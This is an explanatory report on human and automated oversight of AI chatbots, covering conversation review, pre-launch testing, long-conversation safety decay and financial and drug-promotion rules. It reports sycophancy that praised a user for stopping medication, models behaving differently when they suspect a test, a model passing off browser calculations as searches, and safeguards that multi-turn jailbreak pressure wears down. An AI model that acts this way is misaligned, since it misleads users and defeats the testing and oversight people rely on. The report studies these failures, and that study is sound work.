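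### The people who read the chats

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team there that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing material. A former member, whom the article calls Sarah, felt she was reading people's diaries for a living.

A tiny group of reviewers would fall behind. More than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to OpenAI data reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. Reading one conversation from each person, at five minutes per conversation, would take about 83,000 hours a week, the work of nearly 2,100 full-time staff.

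That is a large number, but Facebook already had far more content reviewers in 2019. A big AI company could afford to read far more than a tiny team can. Finding the right people would be harder, since a conversation about suicide needs a reader who can tell a passing dark thought from a plan. The work can also do lasting harm to the people who do it. Several workers who labelled passages for Sama described it as torture, and the counselling on offer did not prevent lingering psychological effects.

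Reading the record faster would not be enough to protect people either. Sona's clinicians responded quickly to alerts, yet they reached fewer than half of the people concerned. The company behind a general chatbot may have only a user's email address. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced a planned feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. This would give the company an option between doing nothing and calling the police, but only for users who set it up in advance.

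### Reading to train is different from reading to protect

Far more people appear to read ChatGPT conversations to improve the model than to protect its users. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies. Internal documents showed that they were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

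This work can make later conversations safer, and sycophancy was a large part of what went wrong for Brooks. But a contractor who came across the swollen-calf conversation could only give the reply a low rating. Contractors do not see usernames, so they cannot contact the patient. Getting emergency help through a rating form would be slow, because someone at OpenAI would first have to trace the conversation to the account.

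The two kinds of review also need different samples. To improve a model, a company wants a wide range of ordinary conversations, including many in which nothing went wrong, but to protect users it wants to see the few most dangerous ones as soon as possible. It can therefore truthfully report that people read many of its chats, even if hardly any of those people are looking for someone in danger.

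A company also cannot assume that its reviewers do the reading themselves. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026) reports that contractors lost work on OpenAI-related projects for using AI tools despite an explicit ban. If human review is meant to catch what AI systems miss, a reviewer who pastes the text into another AI system defeats that purpose. When the text is a real conversation, pasting it may also send someone's private thoughts to another company.

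### How much privacy does oversight cost?

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and every form of later review exposes some of this to strangers. One person who works on Project Lily told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

Hiding usernames gives limited protection because the context a reviewer needs to judge a reply can also identify the user. Contractors may see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI runs a Privacy Filter to remove personal details first, but warns in its documentation that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

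OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media, which revealed the project, asked where it told users that people might read their chats, but it later pointed to a help page. Constantin argues that European law requires more. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that an organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them. On this reading, a company must tell users about its reviewers even if it removes usernames. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have switched on the relevant setting, and Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

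Users can opt out of having their chats used to improve ChatGPT, though this does not remove earlier chats that were already eligible, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026). Opting out does not stop safety monitoring. This is reasonable, because a person planning an attack could otherwise avoid monitoring by changing a setting, but it means no ordinary user can be sure that nobody will read their conversations with ChatGPT.

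Small services may have fewer safeguards. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed the developer of Seewa.AI, a companion chatbot, who reads users' conversations himself from what he called his "back office". Users also upload photographs, about a third of which are tagged as "intimate". His moderation tool had flagged one conversation, out of thousands, as possible child sexual abuse material. Somebody needed to review that conversation, but that doesn't justify letting the same person freely read all the others.

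#### Deleting the record

Deleting conversations promptly limits what a reviewer, a thief or a court can see, but also what a service can learn. Brodeur and colleagues waited eight weeks before establishing the final diagnoses of AMIE's patients. A service that deleted every conversation after 30 days could not then check whether its advice had been right.

A service could keep flagged conversations for longer and delete the rest. This works for problems the software already recognises. But if doctors discover a year later that the model has been giving bad advice about blood thinners, the service will have deleted the conversations that would show how many people received it, because nothing about them looked suspicious at the time.

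#### Summaries instead of transcripts

Software can also read the conversations and show people only the general patterns. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. An AI model first extracts basic features from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. Other software groups similar conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each group, and Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations. Analysts can browse the remaining groups without opening an individual chat.

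Grouping similar conversations can reveal a use that nobody had thought to search for, or a group of accounts doing the same strange thing. It protects privacy well because it removes details particular to one person, but the loss of those details also means it cannot replace a safety reviewer. Suppose the system hides any group with fewer than 100 people, and the assistant has told 60 patients with possible blood clots to rest. Those patients will either be hidden or become part of a larger group with a title such as "questions about leg pain", which gives no sign that the advice was wrong.

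An analyst who already suspects a specific failure could have the model check every conversation in the group for it and report only how many contain it. If the count is 60, the company can correct the model without anyone reading a transcript, but it has to identify the 60 patients to warn them.

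## Can testing a system before launch replace checking its words?

If a service finds that its model has told 60 patients with possible blood clots to rest, it can correct the model. Somebody then has to decide whether the corrected version is fit to talk to patients. Since nobody can read its answers in advance, developers test it and approve it if it does well enough.

Testing measures how often a voice assistant fails on particular questions under particular conditions, so a team that approves the assistant can't vouch for each answer the way a clinician vouches for a letter. Suppose testers hold 3,000 practice conversations about leg pain and the assistant never misses a clot. By the same calculation as for AMIE's uneventful conversations, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. If 200,000 patients then ask about leg pain, up to 200 of them could still get bad advice. Even that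 figure assumes that testers notice every failure and that real patients talk like the practice ones.

Testing can also reveal recurring mistakes that reading a single letter does not. If the model makes the same mistake in one draft out of 50, a clinician who sees one draft cannot tell, but 3,000 tests would produce about 60 examples before any patient was at risk.

### Prompts chosen because they are hard

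The simplest kind of test is to give the old and new versions of a model the same fixed set of prompts and compare the scores.

OpenAI tested GPT-Live in this way on recordings that users had agreed to share and on synthetic speech. For the synthetic speech, it wrote prompts based on its safety policies and aimed them at rare and borderline cases. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

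| Category | Real audio: predecessor | Real audio: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic audio: predecessor | Synthetic audio: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

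Besides the drop in the emotional reliance score on real audio, OpenAI notes that GPT-Live-1 mini, the version for free users, fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on sexual content in the same test. Neither drop was statistically significant, but this is only mildly reassuring because the system card does not give the number of recordings. If the score is the share of safe replies, a drop from 0.88 to 0.82 could easily be chance with 100 recordings per model, but almost certainly not with 1,000.

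The emotional reliance scores rose by 19 points on synthetic audio but fell by six on real audio. A developer who had tested only synthetic audio would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. OpenAI warns that good results on the synthetic set may not translate into good behaviour with real users.

OpenAI also warns that neither set of scores is a failure rate. It chose recordings that the older models had handled badly, so a score of 0.82 does not mean that 18% of conversations about loneliness go wrong, and the true figure could be far lower.

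Choosing cases this way probably also inflates the new model's scores. If two models each fail on one prompt in ten, but on different prompts, a test made up of the old model's failures will make the new one look much better. The lower score on emotional reliance is therefore a little more worrying.

A test that uses recordings also cannot show whether GPT-Live would detect that its advice had confused someone, or what it would say when that person interrupted, because a recording stays the same whatever the system replies.

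### People who try to make it fail

Red teamers can react to the system's replies and change their approach when one line of attack fails. OpenAI's red teamers tested GPT-Live in several languages. Their tests included childlike voices, impersonation, scams, distorted audio, and conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance.

The red-teamers began before the model had any safety training, to establish a baseline, and completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards. The early rounds led them to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, and showed that voice cloning and impersonation needed less attention. OpenAI concluded that its fixes were robust, but the system card gives no numbers from the red-teaming.

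Red-teaming numbers would be hard to interpret in any case. If a red teamer needs 40 attempts to get a dangerous answer, the developer learns that the fault exists, but not how many ordinary users will come across it. Red teamers are also experts who attack the model deliberately, unlike ordinary users such as the patient with the swollen calf.

### A trial run that nobody hears

Real conversations are the obvious source of realistic tests. Before launching GPT-Live, OpenAI ran what Uberti and Malkani call a silent test. The company sent the audio from a small but growing share of ChatGPT Voice calls to both Advanced Voice Mode and GPT-Live, and users heard only Advanced Voice Mode.

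This engineering test showed that the servers could run out of capacity sooner than expected, that routing calls to distant computers slowed them down, and that long calls and reconnections caused faults that short load tests had rarely exposed. Uberti and Malkani do not describe anyone judging whether GPT-Live's answers were safe.

The set-up would not have suited that purpose anyway, because the users were answering a different system. Suppose Advanced Voice Mode asks a patient how long their calf has been swollen, while GPT-Live, which the patient cannot hear, asks about recent travel. The patient replies, "Three days." GPT-Live has now received an answer to a question it did not ask, and its conversation makes no sense from then on.

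The team found that the deployed configuration differed from the one it had tested. This matters for safety because approval of the tested version would not fully cover what users received. OpenAI responded by comparing its systems with configurations known to be good.

### Replaying old conversations

Replay avoids the problem of mismatched questions by letting the new model answer only once. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this with typed chats. The researchers choose users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep everything that came before each one, and replace the old model's reply with one from the new model. Software searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds. After the launch, the researchers count again in real traffic to see how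 well the earlier counts predicted the results.

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. It forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Across the forecasts for several GPT-5 models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

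Williams and colleagues also measured how well hard prompts predict what happens after a launch, using 13 cases in which the real rate of some disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 12 of them, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. Tests built from prompts that earlier models had failed on were right in seven, about what chance would give. GPT-Live's real-audio test is built in a similar way, so its scores are probably a weak guide to whether failures became more or less common.

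Replay can also fail. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT, which engineers may be able to fix. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates barely changed.

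The method cannot reliably measure behaviour that appears in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A service that sent a billion replies a day could produce up to 5,000 of these failures daily without the test revealing them.

Replay is also poor at detecting harm that builds up over several replies. The old model wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation, and the software graded only the final reply, which came from the new model. If a new model gradually encouraged people to withdraw from their friends, its first reply in a conversation the old model had started might look kind. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but those forecasts concerned faults that a grader could find in a single reply.

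### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. For example, ChatGPT might refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules.

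Testing for this requires a long conversation, and people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the user. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) gave the simulated user a harmful goal and had it keep pressing. The goal was to get either specialised medical advice that should come from a professional or information about building weapons. They tested three models whose weights anyone can download. Another model, Llama Guard, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

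For short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message, so each conversation branched into 2,048 paths. They repeated this ten times for each model and goal. For long conversations, they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and goal, because the number of branches soon becomes unmanageable. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

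| Model and goal | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of these models would have scored nearly perfect on a test that stopped after one reply. Most of the decline came within the first six replies, so a somewhat longer test would have caught it.

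The simulated user's messages tended to look safer as the conversation went on, while the assistant's replies became less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. They add that an innocent-looking follow-up, such as "and how much of that?", may still pursue the original goal.

The study tested fairly small models on only two harmful goals, and no human checked the labels. Few real users would push for the same forbidden answer 50 times. The results are good evidence that safety on the first reply is a poor guide to safety later in a conversation, but not of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

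Other researchers have found declines over fewer turns. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng (2026) tested three leading models in long mental health conversations. The models crossed a safety boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the pressure followed a fixed progression, and after 4.64 when the tester adapted to their replies. This suggests that fixed scripts can make a model look safer than it is. Cheng attributes the danger less to forbidden words, which filters catch easily, than to the models' attempts to comfort people.

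In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models specialised for medicine dropped below 4.0 by the third turn. A medical model may therefore be less safe in this respect, even though a hospital might reasonably expect it to be safer.

Accuracy can decline even when the user doesn't want anything harmful. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models became less committed to their first answer when a user kept raising alternatives, and worse at recognising a correct explanation when the user offered one. The assistant might first tell the patient with the swollen calf that it could be a clot. If the patient then asks whether it might be a strain, a cramp or the new running shoes, the assistant could end up agreeing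 with the last suggestion.

#### Has the problem gone away?

Developers have worked on this weakness. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains in long conversations, with safe responses improving by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

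Those percentages are hard to interpret without the starting points, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI still called recognizing risk that emerges over time a "difficult, long-term challenge".

In the studies published in 2026, models still weakened over many turns. None tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2, which may weaken less. Before relying on that, a developer has to test its model in conversations as long as the ones its users have.

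### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of pre-launch testing came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI had not set out to measure sycophancy. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

The new version went through four main kinds of check:

- In automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, it generally did well.
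- The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy.
- Expert testers spent time talking to it, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and seemed to like it.

OpenAI followed the good scores despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was especially unhelpful because it relied on users to judge a fault that users tended to enjoy in experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues.

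OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training as an extra signal of what counted as a good reply. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

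Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the user reports made in the meantime. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it praised them for speaking their truth. Another said that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT insisted they were a messenger from God.

Almost any clinician who read the reply about medication would have refused to send it. OpenAI's reviewers were approving a model, so they could have blocked that reply only if a test produced it and someone took it seriously enough. Their mistake also reached far more people than a bad letter would, because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

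OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good, and planned to give some updates to volunteers first. That July, Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not verify the changes. Allan Brooks's three-week delusion began in May, after OpenAI had restored the old version, so the rollback had not removed the underlying tendency.

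### How long does an approval last?

A letter stays the same after a clinician approves it, but a model can change after it is tested. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly a year, or about one every ten weeks. If a hospital spent three months evaluating the model, patients could already be using a different version by the time the report was finished. OpenAI concluded that no launch is "small".

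A system's behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI's emergency fix was a new set of instructions, which took effect without retraining. GPT-Live also gets answers from a separate reasoning model, and their safety depends partly on that model's training. Updating the reasoning model could therefore change what a patient hears even if the voice model is unchanged.

Memory also limits what testing can show, because testers who start each conversation with a blank history are testing a version that a regular user may never use. Suppose a patient told the assistant months ago that they hate hospitals and that doctors always overreact. If their calf later swells, the assistant may be more likely to suggest waiting. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

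An approval should therefore specify the whole combination tested, including the models, instructions, filters and memory settings, and lapse when any part changes in a way that could affect the answers. Replay makes frequent retesting practical because it is mostly automated. Expert testers cannot repeat weeks of conversation after every change, although they were the ones who noticed something wrong in April 2025.

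### What if the model suspects a test?

All these methods assume that a system behaves in testing roughly as it will in use. On 2 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, reported evidence that makes this assumption less safe. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-launch test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

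A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic's own audit looked for cases where the suspicion did change how a model behaved, as Cheema (2026) explains in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

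A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task. When the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

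Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and false descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. Models may therefore do worse in tests partly because they guess wrongly what the testers want.

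Much of this evidence comes from models carrying out tasks on computers, and it may not apply equally to a conversation about a sore leg. But a model could still recognize a test when a synthetic voice reads out a carefully worded borderline question, and GPT-Live's system card does not report whether the model did.

Real conversations contain fewer clues that suggest a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replayed ones and nearly all of the traditional tests. But replay checks only one reply at a time. To test a whole conversation, a person or another model has to play the user, and the system may recognise that it is being tested.

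## How have rules that required prior approval adapted to live talk?

AI developers can often choose between checking what a system says and testing the system as a whole. US brokerage firms have less choice, because a qualified person must approve much of what they publish before investors see it. Their regulator also had to decide how to treat live online conversation long before chatbots could recommend funds.

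The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Its Rule 2210 divides their written communications by audience:

- A retail communication reaches more than 25 retail customers within 30 days.
- Correspondence reaches 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days.
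- An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors.

With some exceptions, a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. Firms have more freedom in how they review the other two kinds. All communications must be fair, balanced and not misleading.

### From chat rooms to chatbots

In March 1999 FINRA's predecessor, NASD, decided to treat a broker's comments in an internet chat room like an in-person presentation to investors. It wrote this position into its rules in 2003, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-06*. A principal could not approve an unscripted answer in advance, so the firm had to supervise the speaker instead.

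FINRA still treats scripted and unscripted seminar talks differently. According to its published answers on Rule 2210, a principal must approve a sales script before a broker uses it with more than 25 retail investors. A broker who gives the same talk unscripted needs no approval, though the firm must train its brokers and check that they follow its procedures.

In January 2010, Notice 10-06 applied the same idea to social media. A principal had to approve static content, such as a profile page, before it went online. Real-time posts needed supervision but not prior approval. A blog needed prior approval unless the blogger used it to talk with readers in real time. Frequent updates alone did not make it interactive.

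FINRA let firms supervise interactive posts by reading a sample afterwards or searching for particular words. But it suggested that firms consider banning interactive messages that recommended a specific investment unless a principal had already approved the content. It also suggested the option of having brokers use approved templates and get a principal's approval for each recommendation. So even in 2010, FINRA recognized that live talk might need something like deferral when the stakes were high.

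The exception for interactive posts became part of Rule 2210 itself in February 2013. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-18*, published in 2017, added that before a firm allows staff to conduct business by text message or chat, it must be able to keep records of those messages.

In May 2024 FINRA applied its existing categories of communications to chatbots. A chatbot's messages may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. The firm is responsible for the content whether a person or an AI system wrote it. In *Communications with the Public*, part of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA also tells firms to supervise their chatbot sessions and keep records of them.

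FINRA could relax prior approval for live talk partly because other controls on brokers remained. Brokers have passed licensing exams, and their firms can train, discipline or dismiss them. A chatbot has no licence, so a firm that treats it like a broker in a chat room and does not approve its messages needs some other reason to trust them.

### The same recommendation in two forms

Suppose a firm wants to tell people that its Alder Growth Fund, a fictional fund, is a good choice for their savings. If it says this on a web page, a principal must approve the page first. Because the page promotes a specific fund, the firm must also file it with FINRA within ten business days of first use. If the firm adds its own comparison with rival funds, it must instead file the page at least ten business days before use and make any changes FINRA requires.

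Suppose a customer tells the firm's chatbot that they have $40,000 in savings and will retire in two years, and the chatbot recommends the same fund. If the message reaches only this customer, it is correspondence, and Rule 2210 does not require a principal to approve it. But if the chatbot gives 26 customers the same recommendation within 30 days, the firm may have sent a retail communication.

| | Web page | Chatbot reply to one customer | Same reply to 26 customers in 30 days |
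|---|---|---|---|
| Likely category | Retail communication | Correspondence | Possibly a retail communication |
| Prior approval under the current rule | Required | Left to the firm's procedures | Possibly required |
| Prior approval under FINRA's 2026 proposal | Left to the firm's procedures | Left to the firm's procedures | Left to the firm's procedures |

FINRA did not explain in its 2024 answer how similar two replies must be to count as the same communication. A language model may phrase the same recommendation in 26 different ways. The exception for interactive forums might help the firm, but a private chat window may not count as a forum.

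The current rule also checks the web page more strictly than the chat, though the web page may be the less dangerous of the two. Its readers know that it was not written for them, while the customer in the chat has described their circumstances and has good reason to think the answer takes them into account. A growth fund could be a poor choice for a customer who needs the money in two years, and a principal who approved the same sentence for the website would have had no way to know about that need.

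Other rules fill part of the gap. FINRA points out that when a firm uses AI to recommend an investment to a retail customer, the firm is subject to Regulation Best Interest, a federal rule that requires it to act in the customer's best interest. The rule makes the firm answerable for the recommendation but does not require a person to review it before the customer sees it.

### The proposal to let firms choose

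In July 2026 FINRA proposed to stop requiring prior approval for most retail communications. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) gives two main reasons.

The line between static and interactive content has blurred. A social media post looks static because only its author can change the text, but other users can comment on it and share it in real time. The distinction is also a poor guide to risk. A paid influencer with no financial training can mislead investors as easily in a static post as in a live one.

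The other reason is AI. A firm can't tell which standard applies until it knows how widely a message will circulate and whether the message recommends or promotes anything. That is hard to know when software produces many messages quickly.

Under the proposal, each firm would write procedures that determine which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. FINRA lists eight factors to consider, and firms could add others:

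1. How complex the product is, and how well the firm or its staff know it.
2. The qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including anyone paid to contribute to it or who endorsed it.
3. Whether it makes a recommendation or promotes something the firm sells.
4. Whether it promotes a product offered through an affiliate or another company.
5. Whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or person.
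6. Whether it includes performance figures, rankings or comparisons.
7. The medium and the way the firm distributes it.
8. Any earlier problems with similar products, services or methods.

A firm that stopped approving everything in advance would have to train its staff in the procedures and document the training. It would also have to monitor whether staff followed the procedures, follow up when they did not, and keep evidence of all this to show FINRA on request. The standards for what a firm may tell investors would stay the same, and research reports for retail investors would still need approval before use.

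Several factors point towards prior approval for the Alder Growth Fund message, which makes a recommendation and promotes one of the firm's own products. The chatbot's version also appears tailored to one person. But FINRA does not give the factors weights, so two careful firms could reach different decisions.

With a web page, a firm can apply the factors to finished text. With a chatbot, it would have to decide in advance which kinds of reply need approval, such as any that recommend a fund. Software would then have to recognise such a reply and hold it for a person to approve. Like the deferral in Google's g-AMIE, this would fail whenever the software missed a recommendation.

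#### What do the filings show about prior approval?

FINRA's figures allow a rough check on how well the existing rule works. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff reviewed 172,898 required filings made after a communication's first use and 4,501 made before. A principal has to approve a communication before the firm files it, but FINRA found that 10% of those filed after first use, or about 17,000, did not fully comply with the rule.

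These figures show that principals, like the physicians who edited AI-drafted messages, let many errors through. They do not show how much good the approvals did, because they leave out the errors that principals corrected before filing. Some of the violations were technical, and the filings cover only certain products and firms.

Among communications filed before use, 24% failed to comply. Most of these failures came from new firms, which have to file widely distributed material in advance for a year. About 69% of their 1,295 filings failed to comply. Excluding new firms, the failure rate for advance filings falls to roughly 6%.

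FINRA argues that the need for prior review varies a great deal. Under its proposal, new firms would still have to file in advance for a year, but the year would start when a firm first files something, because many now wait months before filing. Firms could file most comparisons between funds after publishing them. About 13% of the 1,315 comparisons filed in advance had a problem.

Under that change, investors could see a misleading comparison for about 25 business days, or five weeks, before FINRA objected. A firm could wait ten business days to file the comparison, and FINRA took 15 business days on average to review such filings in 2025. FINRA acknowledges that more investors might act on false information before anyone corrects it, but considers the risk low.

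FINRA also concedes that ending mandatory approval "may reduce oversight of some communications". It does not expect a material loss of protection, because firms would remain responsible for what they publish and could concentrate on riskier material. This is plausible, but the filing figures cannot confirm it, because a principal had already approved every communication they cover.

#### What did commenters think?

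Several commenters supported the change but disagreed about what should replace approval. Gupta (2026), in *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*, wrote as an individual who works on financial models. He argued that checking a message is a reasonable control when a person drafts it, but when a model drafts ten thousand, "reviewing any one of them is theater". He wanted firms to test the model against the rule's own standards before using it, monitor its output, and send high-risk messages to a person. He also wanted someone independent of the team using the model to challenge the results.

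Testing the model cannot guarantee that an individual reply is acceptable, but Gupta's plan keeps human review for performance claims and complex products, where a single bad reply could cost someone a lot of money.

Collins also supported a more flexible approach, but objected that a firm might keep every podcast, video and AI-written message without anyone looking at most of them. FINRA had not explained whether a firm must review every item to decide how risky it is, or whether a sample would be enough. Nor had FINRA explained how it would judge the sample.

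The question matters because some firms already review messages badly. FINRA's oversight report lists firms that chose inadequate samples or failed to use targeted keyword searches, and others that did not review messages in every language they did business in. Under the proposal, more of the protection would depend on this kind of review.

The International Council for Derivative Trading, which sells professional qualifications and so has an interest in the outcome, objected to the second factor because a firm can see whether a message contains a recommendation but has no agreed way to judge its author's qualifications (ICFDT, 2026). AI makes this harder, because the author is partly a model, a prompt and a template. The council suggested assessing whoever checked the AI output and recording that person's name. This would give a firm somebody to assess for a batch of drafted emails. In a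 live chat, nobody checks the reply before it is sent, so the nearest equivalent is the person who approved the chatbot for use.

State regulators had raised a more basic concern a year earlier, when FINRA asked for views on technology in the workplace. Their association, NASAA (2025), warned that AI systems can give investors false information and that firms could cause unintended harm by using technology they had not fully understood and tested. Although it predates the 2026 proposal, the warning is relevant to it because a firm that does not understand its chatbot is poorly placed to decide which of its messages are low-risk.

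#### Where does the proposal stand?

The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, and FINRA does not appear to have submitted a final version to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that oversees it. Until the SEC approves a change, principals must keep approving retail communications.

This could take a long time. In October 2026 the SEC approved a separate change to Rule 2210 that lets firms show some investors projected returns. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) traces that idea to February 2017. SEC staff approved an earlier version in July 2024, but the commission put it on hold days later.

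The new exception is also hard to apply to chatbots, because firms may give projections only to people with the resources and expertise to evaluate them, and generally not to the mass public. A chatbot open to every customer would have to check whether the person asking qualified before it mentioned a target return.

### Drug promotion

Federal law generally prevents the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from requiring prior approval of prescription drug advertisements. Companies instead send the agency their promotional material when they first use it. But makers of drugs approved under an accelerated procedure must normally submit material at least 30 days before using it.

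Even sending a copy on first use is difficult when a company answers questions online, because every new reply could count as new material. In January 2014 the FDA published draft guidance on blogs, social networks and other interactive media. Under the draft, a company submits a site, including its interactive parts, when the site first appears. The company then sends the FDA a monthly list of the public sites where it is still active, without having to submit each exchange.

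Under the FDA's draft guidance, if the agency cannot see a site because access is restricted, the company submits the content of the discussion every month. A private conversation with a drug company's chatbot looks more like a restricted site than a public one. No outsider can visit it, and the FDA could not use a monthly list of web addresses to find out what patients had heard. But the draft predates today's chatbots, and a month's conversations could run to millions of words.

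FINRA and the FDA both gave up some control over individual live messages. FINRA relies instead on the firm to supervise its staff, and the FDA's draft relies on being able to review the conversation later, but neither approach protects the first person to receive a bad answer.

### Duties written for AI conversation

Newer rules address conversations with AI systems directly. None of the three below generally requires a person to approve each reply.

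| Rule | Before the exchange | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft measures on human-like AI (December 2025) | Prepare crisis replies; collect emergency contacts for some users | A person takes over in a suicide crisis | Contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| California's SB 243 | Maintain and publish a crisis protocol | Refer users to crisis services; remind known minors to take breaks | Report to the state every year |
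| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Design the system so people can oversee it | Monitor the system and be able to stop it | Be able to disregard or reverse its output |

#### China

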